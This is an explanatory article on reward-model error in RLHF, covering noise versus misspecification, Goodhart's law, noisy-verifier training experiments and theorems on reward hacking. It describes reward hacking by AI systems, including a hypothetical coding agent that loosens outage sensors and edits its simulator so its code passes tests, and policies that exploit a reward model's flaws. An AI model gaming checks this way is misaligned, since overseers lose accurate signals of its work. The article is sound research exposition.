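# Noisy or misspecified? Diagnosing why a reward model and the intended goal diverge

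## What a reward model is and how it can be wrong

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models need one because no formula can tell them whether an answer is helpful, true or safe, and no company can pay people to grade every answer that a training run produces. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

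The score is only an estimate, and training optimizes strongly for it, so it can go up while the answers stay the same or get worse. Some researchers think the main cause is noise in the estimate, while others think the score measures the wrong thing to begin with. The meaning of either claim depends on how developers build and use the score.

### From comparisons to a score

Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so most reward models learn from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that it is good to check a recent source. The person picks the second answer, and that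 choice is recorded as one label. The label does not show how much the correct name, the caution and the extra length each mattered to the person.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such picks into scores. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent, and a lead of 3 to 95 percent. So the formula predicts that people will choose inconsistently, and more so when the scores are close.

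To fit a reward model, developers add a small layer to a language model that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score (Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For each labelled pair, they compute both answers' scores and then a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the chosen answer's score is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, usually in a single pass over the data because more passes risk overfitting.

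The predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. A raw score of 3.0 is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets this point by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's answers average zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a different constant can be added for each prompt, and uses a small penalty during training to determine these constants.

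### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the AI system under training, seen as a rule that produces responses to prompts. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n: sample n responses, score them all, keep the top one. Nothing in the policy itself changes. Reinforcement learning does change it, adjusting its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting point:

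maximize: average reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability. If a policy always gives one answter that the old policy gave once in a thousand tries, its divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by e^(r/τ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

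Best-of-n also moves the policy, in effect, and its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. For years papers gave this expression as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n gets. The bound is close to the true value when every response is so improbable that n samples almost never repeat one. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same gain. KL can therefore be used to rank two runs of one method by how strongly they optimized, but not to rank a reinforcement learning run against a best-of-n run.

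A reward model that predicts labels well can still cause trouble when a policy is optimized hard against it. One reason is that the optimized policy produces a different population of responses from the one the reward model learned from, including answers that were rare or absent in the training data. Another reason is selection. The highest-scoring of sixteen responses ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it, and the score does not show how much each contributes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalizes this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. The rule e^(r/τ) then amplifies both components, and the paper constructs a two-point case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

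### Three parts of the error

"Overrates" lumps together errors with quite different origins. To separate them, take one response and consider four scores for it: the proxy reward, the average proxy over retrainings, the score that the labels express in the limit, and the intended reward. Then add and subtract the two middle ones:

proxy − intended = (proxy − average over retrainings) + (average over retrainings − labels in the limit) + (labels in the limit − intended)

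This is plain arithmetic and holds for any response. The content is in the definitions.

Retraining here means repeating training with the same design choices but new random draws. We collect new labels from the same pool of labellers and use new random seeds, but keep the base model's recipe and the dataset size the same. Noise is the difference between this particular proxy and the average of the proxies from many such retrainings.

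"Labels in the limit" means the score that a Bradley–Terry fit would give with unlimited labels and a model free to assign any score to any response. Model-class error is the difference between this score and the average score over retrainings. It occurs when the reward model cannot represent the limiting score or does not tend to learn it. Target error is the remaining gap, between the limiting score and what the designers wanted.

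In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The response is long, tidy and confident, but it doesn't properly address an important interaction between them. We assign a score of zero on all four scales to a short, plain reference answer to the same prompt.

| Score | Value | Implied chance of beating the reference |
|---|---|---|
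| Proxy reward | 3.0 | 95% |
| Average over retrainings | 2.2 | 90% |
| Labels in the limit | 2.0 | 88% |
| Intended reward | 0.5 | 62% |

The total error is 2.5. Noise accounts for 0.8 of it, perhaps because this batch of labels happened to contain many well-liked bulleted lists. Model-class error accounts for 0.2, as the base model may be biased towards a confident tone. Target error accounts for the other 1.5, perhaps because the labellers, who had a minute per comparison and knew no pharmacology, really did like the response. With τ = 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of this response against the reference by about 20. Under the intended reward, the factor would be 1.6.

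The parts can also have opposite signs. In another retraining, the noise might be −0.8 and the proxy 1.4, which is closer to the truth by luck. But optimization uses one reward model rather than averaging over retrainings, and it selects the responses that model scores highly. These tend to be responses where the model's noise is positive, so even if the noise averages to zero over all responses, it is positive on average over the selected ones.

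*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also splits the error into three terms, but splits it differently. Its "sampling error" comes from the finite number of prompts and sampled responses in policy training and does not depend on how many labels were used to train the reward model.

### What anyone can measure, and the price

Of the four numbers in the table, only the 3.0 is there to be read off. It costs one run of the reward model.

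Estimating the 2.2 requires training the reward model repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) spent 51 hours on four data-centre GPUs training one small reward model, then 7 more hours training ten separate scoring layers on top of a shared, frozen network. The ten layers' scores varied widely, with a variance of about 3 to 14 on a single response. At a variance of 4, the average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.6, nearly as much as the 0.8 of noise in the example. Because all ten layers share one network, their spread also leaves out any variation from retraining that network. Eisenstein and colleagues captured this variation by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuning each one five times. That is feasible at 3 billion parameters, their largest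 size, but hard to imagine for a frontier model. Neither team bought new labels for each retraining, which a full estimate would also require.

The 2.0 is a limit that nobody observes, though estimates approach it slowly as labels of the same kind accumulate. Telling 2.0 from 2.2 means telling an 88 percent preference rate from a 90 percent one. It takes around 1,100 fresh comparisons between this one response and the reference for that difference to reach two standard errors. Collecting so many human labels is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which produces labels at almost no cost. But the gold model is then both the labeller and the goal, so target error is zero by construction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and actual human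 intent.

The designers cannot measure the 0.5 directly. They can approximate it with an anchor, here perhaps a pharmacist who looks the interaction up, but this takes an expert's time for each response. The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on held-out labels, cannot replace the anchor because it compares the proxy with more labels from the same source. A reward model could pass that check perfectly and still be off by the full 1.5.

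### Random labels, systematic errors

Labels can be random and still contain a systematic error, so disagreement between labellers does not show that noise is the problem. Suppose that labellers, shown two equally good answers, pick the longer one 60 percent of the time. Two labellers will agree on only 52 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. But with enough labels, the reward model will learn a bonus for length of 0.4. Collecting more labels of this kind will make the estimate of that bonus more precise, but will not remove it.

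Target error can occur without any labeller making a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Those customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they are 80 percent of users and each loses one unit of usefulness when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain ten. Mentioning the grant gains the average user 1.2 units, but four in five labels favour leaving it out, even though everyone reported their own preference correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the alternatives, which does not account for how much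 anyone gains or loses.

The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* goes further and questions whether a single number can represent preferences, since they change over time, depend on framing, have several dimensions and can be cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, and fitting scores to them only produces the Borda ranking. The information lost in that fit also counts as target error under the definitions above.

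Other systematic errors don't come from labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different language models, Gemma and Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models shrank until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. Chatbot users rarely ask for one-word answers to grand questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large such errors are in practice. But it shows that the base model can bias the scores even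 when the labels are the same.

It also shows that the three-way split is imprecise. Christian and colleagues varied the dataset size and found that roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were enough to mitigate the Gemma–Llama difference, though a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that size. So part of the base model's influence fades with more data, even though every retraining at a given size shares it. At any finite size, the middle term of the equation combines this fading part with true model-class error, which would remain even with unlimited labels. The example assumes that its 0.2 is entirely model-class error. In a real case, checking this would require training on larger datasets.

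### How this relates to Goodhart's law

Much of the literature sorts these failures differently, by way of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus random scatter, so choosing a high proxy also selects for lucky scatter.
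- **Extremal:** optimization reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the fitted relation was too crude or because things work differently out there.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes on a feature that went along with the goal without producing it.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that the metric decides.

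Regressional Goodhart looks like another name for noise, and Gao and colleagues give a formula for it. If the intended reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of each extra point of proxy reward that reflects intended reward equals the variance of the intended reward divided by the total variance. When the intended reward has four times the variance of the noise, that share is 80 percent, and the intended reward keeps rising as long as the proxy reward does.

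But that formula measures scatter across responses, while the three-part split defines noise as variation across retrainings. Labellers might consistently prefer some feature unrelated to quality, such as a particular turn of phrase. The resulting error looks like scatter across responses, and it harms best-of-n exactly as the formula predicts. It is still target error, so it is the same in every retraining, and more labels from those people won't remove it.

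Extremal Goodhart can also involve either model-class error or noise. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for the estimated relation between proxy and goal to be crude because the model was too simple, which is model-class error, or because there were too few observations, which can be noise. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate the second case. On a summarization task, their 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The failure appears away from the training data, as expected for extremal Goodhart, but much of it changes with the seed.

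Gao and colleagues illustrate causal Goodhart with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes long answers that lack information. Whether this is target error depends on how the labellers judge padding, which the taxonomy doesn't cover. If padding misleads them into giving higher ratings, it is target error. If they would mark padding down but saw too few padded answers, the fault lies in what the reward model learned from its data.

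Adversarial Goodhart doesn't correspond to any of the three parts, because they describe how wrong a response's score is, not how the response came about. A policy that deliberately looks for flaws in its reward model could exploit any of the three, the 0.8 as readily as the 1.5. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were capable of them.

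## The view that divergence is mostly noise

If a reward model's score is inexact and someone optimizes it hard, the proxy reward can drift far from the intended reward even when the labels are right on average and the model has no consistent bias. On this view, a large gap between the two rewards is mostly the result of selecting the highest scorers on an imperfect measure, and better measurement would close it. The case rests on elementary statistics about selection and on experiments with verifiers that make random errors. The researchers who ran these experiments argue only that training can tolerate random errors, not that most real errors are random.

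### Picking the best by a noisy score

Suppose each response has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is the error, and that V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because V and X have the same distribution, swapping them makes no difference to the sum, so for any given U they have equal expected values. These add up to U, so the expected V is U/2, and on average half of a high score is error.

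The variances of V and X add, so U has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51. In best-of-n with n = 100, the response with the highest proxy score therefore has, on average, a proxy score of about √2 × 2.51 = 3.55 and a true value of about half that, 1.77.

| n | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if V itself did the ranking |
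|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between proxy score and true quality grows from 1.77 to 2.72 as n goes from 100 to 10,000, but true quality keeps rising too. Picking the response with the highest proxy score is still the best available choice, though it is less efficient than it looks. The best of 100 by the noisy score is about as good as the best of 16 by a perfect one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same split, because multiplying each response's probability by e^(U/τ) raises the average proxy score by 2/τ and the average true value by 1/τ.

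In this example, quality rises by only half as much as the score even though there is nothing for the policy to game. A developer who saw that gap might still suspect gaming. If X really is noise, more labels will shrink it. Cutting the error variance to a quarter of its current value would raise the true value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24.

As with regressional Goodhart in general, though, the arithmetic is the same whether X is noise or target error, so a gap of the predicted size is not evidence for either. The calculation also depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose that one response in 1,000 gets an extra 10 points of proxy score regardless of its quality. Among 100 responses there is usually none of these, and the response with the highest proxy score has an average true value of about 1.6. Among 10,000 there are about ten, one of them almost always has the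 highest proxy score, and the average true value of the top-scoring response drops to about 1.1. Normally distributed errors can therefore explain a widening gap but not a fall in true quality, which requires errors of another kind.

### How random errors weaken the training signal

Verifiers make the question easier to study because their errors are easy to count. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. Developers use verifiers for training mostly in mathematics and programming. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such errors only slow learning or can reverse it.

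The analysis covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. For each question, the policy writes a group of responses and the verifier scores them. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

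Now let the errors be random, so that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. On average a correct response earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a share w of the responses is wrong, the average reward is 1 − FNR − wJ, where FNR is the false negative rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Subtracting this average from the expected reward leaves wJ for a correct response and −(1 − w)J for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give w and −(1 − w), so random errors multiply the whole signal by J. With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, J is 0.7.

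Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives this factor as the standard deviation of the clean rewards divided by that of the noisy ones. With the same error rates, the signal keeps 70 percent of its strength when half the responses are correct, but only 45 percent when one in twenty is. So the same verifier slows learning more on hard questions.

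Rad and colleagues follow the signal through training and get an equation for the share of wrong responses:

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. When J is above zero, w shrinks towards zero however noisy the verifier is. Noise only slows training, which needs about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. When J is zero, correct and wrong responses receive the same reward on average, so training has no direction. When J is below zero, wrong responses receive more reward on average, and w grows until no correct responses are left.

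If this is right, a verifier only has to be better than chance, and real reward models seem to be. El Mansouri and colleagues converted the scores of three published reward models into accept-or-reject verdicts and compared these with known answers. The models' error rates give a J of 0.59 and 0.46 for two mathematics models, and 0.24 for a code model that accepted 53 percent of wrong programs. The team made the wrong answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

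### Training on flipped rewards

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of held-out problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8 percent when trained with correct verdicts, 18.6 percent at J = 0.7, 13.4 percent at J = 0 and 0.16 percent at J = −0.1.

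These results fall in the predicted order. At J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0 percent when every error was a false negative and 14.6 percent when every error was a false positive. A possible reason, from the equation, is that at an accuracy of about 13 percent, false positives make σ more than twice as large, which weakens the signal. The collapse at J = −0.1 fits less well, because a J so close to zero should move the policy slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong responses, which their software scored as zero, pushed the effective J lower. They also leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up, since two passes are too few to show this.

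Other experiments found that heavy noise can reduce accuracy surprisingly little. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards of all responses to a random 40 percent of the questions. This makes J = 0.2, a loss of four-fifths of the signal. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with correct rewards. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed for 50 percent of the questions, where J is zero.

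Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did much the same with Qwen3 8B and short Python tasks. Reversing the rewards of up to 20 percent of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 2.0 points from a baseline of 89.0. These are averages over three to six runs on only 90 test problems. With 20 percent reversed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code also stayed free of noise throughout, so some of the model's improvement may have come from learning the format.

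Their algebra shows how a policy can learn despite such flips. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. At a flip rate of p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, and 1 − 2p equals J when both error rates are p.

Lv and colleagues also tested learned reward models, which are closer to what RLHF uses. They trained policies on open-ended requests with versions of one reward model that were 85, 75 and 65 percent accurate. GPT-4o, judging 200 pairs of answers, preferred the policy from the best version over that from the middle one by a net 4 percent. With 200 pairs the standard error can be as large as 7 points, so this comparison can't distinguish the two policies. The 65 percent version produced a clearly worse policy. These results fit the noise view, but nothing in the design ensured that the weaker versions' extra errors were random.

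### Why the MATH-500 result may flatter the theory

The 72.02 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same study, Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it peaked at 70.21 percent. If a reward that ignores correctness gets within 2 points of the noisy one, most of the rise from 5 percent needed no information about which answers were right. The phrase-trained model later got worse, as its reasoning grew too long to finish, but both figures are peaks.

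The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that purely random rewards raised a sibling model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards correspond to J = 0, where there should be no systematic gain. One suspected cause is that the benchmark leaked into the training data. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to the Llama and OLMo model families. In the flipping experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

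### Larger losses under random noise

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the verdict on each response separately, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points compared with clean training. The table lists some of their results alongside the others, with accuracies in percent.

| Study | Model and test | What the flips hit | J | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
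| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Whole groups | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Single responses | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Single responses | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Single responses | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Single responses | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

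Some rows give peak scores and others give late or final scores, so small differences between studies mean little. But J doesn't predict the size of the loss, since two models with the same J lost 0.2 and 27.4 points on the same test.

Part of this is probably chance, since El Mansouri and colleagues used one fixed random seed. Llama-3.2-3B lost more accuracy under light noise than under heavy noise. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0 percent when trained on GSM8K (school-level word problems) with noisy advantages divided by J. That is well above its result with clean rewards, so the clean runs are not a reliable upper limit.

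Errors also differ in whether they hit single responses or whole groups. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to slow convergence without much effect on the final result. But Plesner and colleagues found that single flips did more harm. At a flip rate of 10 percent, they lowered performance by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for flips of whole groups. Group flips either leave all the comparisons within a group intact or reverse them all, whereas single flips scramble the ranking within it. Most of these experimental comparisons rest on one or two runs.

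Chance also matters more within a run when J is small. The claim that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps comes from a calculation that averages out all sampling luck, but real groups are small. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled five responses per question. In their noisiest setting, a correct answer earned a reward 50 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent, so J was 0.1. The number of responses needed to detect such a difference grows roughly with 1/J², so this setting takes about 100 times as many as a perfect verifier, not the ten times implied by the averaged calculation. A run that stops after a fixed ten passes through the data may stop too early.

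They also switched off ratio clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change a response's probability. In a short follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, two standard forms of clipping raised accuracy under noise by roughly 6 to 7 points. The follow-up had no noise-free run, so clipping might have helped just as much without noise.

Gupta and Joshi also point to the KL penalty. "Rate, not fate" assumes no penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with one, noisy training settles at a lower accuracy than clean training, however long it runs. At the weight they used, 0.01, this effect should be tiny. For the training variant in the table, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(J/0.01). At J = 0.1 that is e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model got a question right once in 100 attempts, the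 ideal solution would get it right more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty therefore cannot explain a loss of 30 points. Too few updates, unclipped steps and sampling luck are better candidates, but no experiment has separated them.

### When errors depend on the response

The derivation of J assumes, as Gupta and Joshi state, that a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Flipping experiments meet this condition because a random draw decides each error. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up, and they caution that this does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

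Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, so J is 0.8, and the wrong answers it accepts are exactly those that end with a confident summary. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average, while a wrong answer with the summary earns 1. Once the policy produces such answers, training favours them over correct ones. As they replace the other wrong answers, the false-positive rate climbs from 10 percent towards 100, and J falls from 0.8 towards −0.1. The J measured before training was accurate for the responses the policy gave then, but training changed the mix of responses.

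Errors in real verifiers don't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs, an error that occurred naturally rather than being injected. The 2026 study trained three families of models on these tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of them, which is what the theory predicts when J is above zero. Plesner and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they used language models as judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 70.4 percent and then fell to 65.2 percent while the judge's own scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1 percent. They did only one run per judge, and the experiment doesn't identify which errors lowered the true scores.

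For learned reward models, the assumption can fail even when every error is noise in the strict sense. Retraining would change those errors, but a frozen reward model makes the same error on the same response throughout a training run, and is likely to make similar errors on similar responses. The policy can therefore learn which kinds of response this particular model overrates. Random flips have no such pattern, so the results on J apply to a frozen reward model only if its errors are too scattered for the policy to learn. Otherwise, true quality can fall just as it would if the reward model measured the wrong thing, even though more labels of the same kind would have corrected the errors.

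## The view that divergence is mostly misspecification

On the misspecification view, more labels or a more accurate judge usually don't help, because the labels, or the instructions the judge follows, don't express what the designers want. People want many things from a response at once, and any score simple enough to train on omits some of them or weights them wrongly. Measuring such a score more precisely makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. Support for this view comes from theorems about how little error a proxy can contain before optimizing it becomes risky, and from experiments in which researchers removed most of the measurement error and still saw a divergence.

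### How strict a safe proxy would have to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable, and so safe to optimize, if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the intended reward. A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders makes the proxy hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is incomplete but unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms higher than another, the owner values that set at least as much. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives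 every room one point, ignoring differences in value, can also be hackable. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because it then scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

But even the first proxy is safe only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, a worse policy can score higher. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise cleaning nothing scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5.

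Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include a continuous range, in which action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all of them exactly as the intended reward does. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, an imperfect but useful unhackable proxy always exists. Training adjusts a language model's word probabilities continuously, so the first result seems to apply to language models.

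The theorem covers any error that changes a ranking, including noise, so it can't show that most errors are misspecification. It does show that removing the noise would not make a proxy safe, because a small error in the target still leaves some change of policy that raises the score and lowers quality. The theorem doesn't establish whether training ever makes that change, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts policies that no training run would find, such as one in which a dishwashing agent neglects the dishes and solves climate change.

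Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a looser test in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the intended reward under some base policy, and the result counts as reward hacking only if the optimized policy does worse on the intended reward than the base policy. By this test, a proxy can contain many errors and still be safe to optimize.

### How much information a safe reward needs

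Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make its objective safe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between two reference values. The upper one is the best that a policy chosen without any information could achieve, which they treat as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI. The lower one is what a capable agent achieves by optimizing an arbitrary reward, and they expect it to be close to zero. (In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers replaced these with the value if nobody deploys an agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.) Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe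 requires

information in the proxy about the intended reward ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the most attainable outcome when it aims for that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the lower reference value plus half its standard deviation.

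With a threshold of 0.5 and a second probability of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least D/p, or about 4 million bits, of information about what the designer wants. One pairwise label supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons, about fifty times as many as the 77,000 in the experiment by Christian and colleagues. D is divided by p because the agent may find that it cannot reach one safe outcome, so the designer must also have specified others.

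Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that a power company rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could patch either loophole after noticing it, but they argue that nobody could list all such loopholes in advance. For such an agent, they imagine millions or billions of outcomes, each with terabytes of information.

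Those numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. Real reward models do generalize between outcomes, correctly or not. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in each cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if the clusters are broad and a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in each, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Nobody knows which case better describes a real coding agent. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and feedback during deployment would reduce how much the designer has to specify in advance.

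The theorem suggests that correcting the error may take so much data that it is never corrected in practice. It does not concern target error as such, because an unlimited supply of honest labels would correct the error. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy carrying very little information still improves on the uninformed policy, as long as optimization pressure stays low enough.

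### Three kinds of wrong reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic experiment with nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. The proxies were hand-written formulas that weren't learned from labels, so they had no sampling error, and any divergence had to come from the formulas themselves.

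They distinguished three kinds of flaw and gave a traffic example of each. A misweighted proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, a city might want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which limits emissions, but penalize acceleration too little. A proxy with the wrong ontology captures a concept through a different quantity, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

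Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as policies grew more capable: three of the four with a wrong ontology, one of the four with wrong weights, and the only one with a wrong scope. The fall was sudden in four of these five cases. When the proxy was average speed at a highway on-ramp, small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

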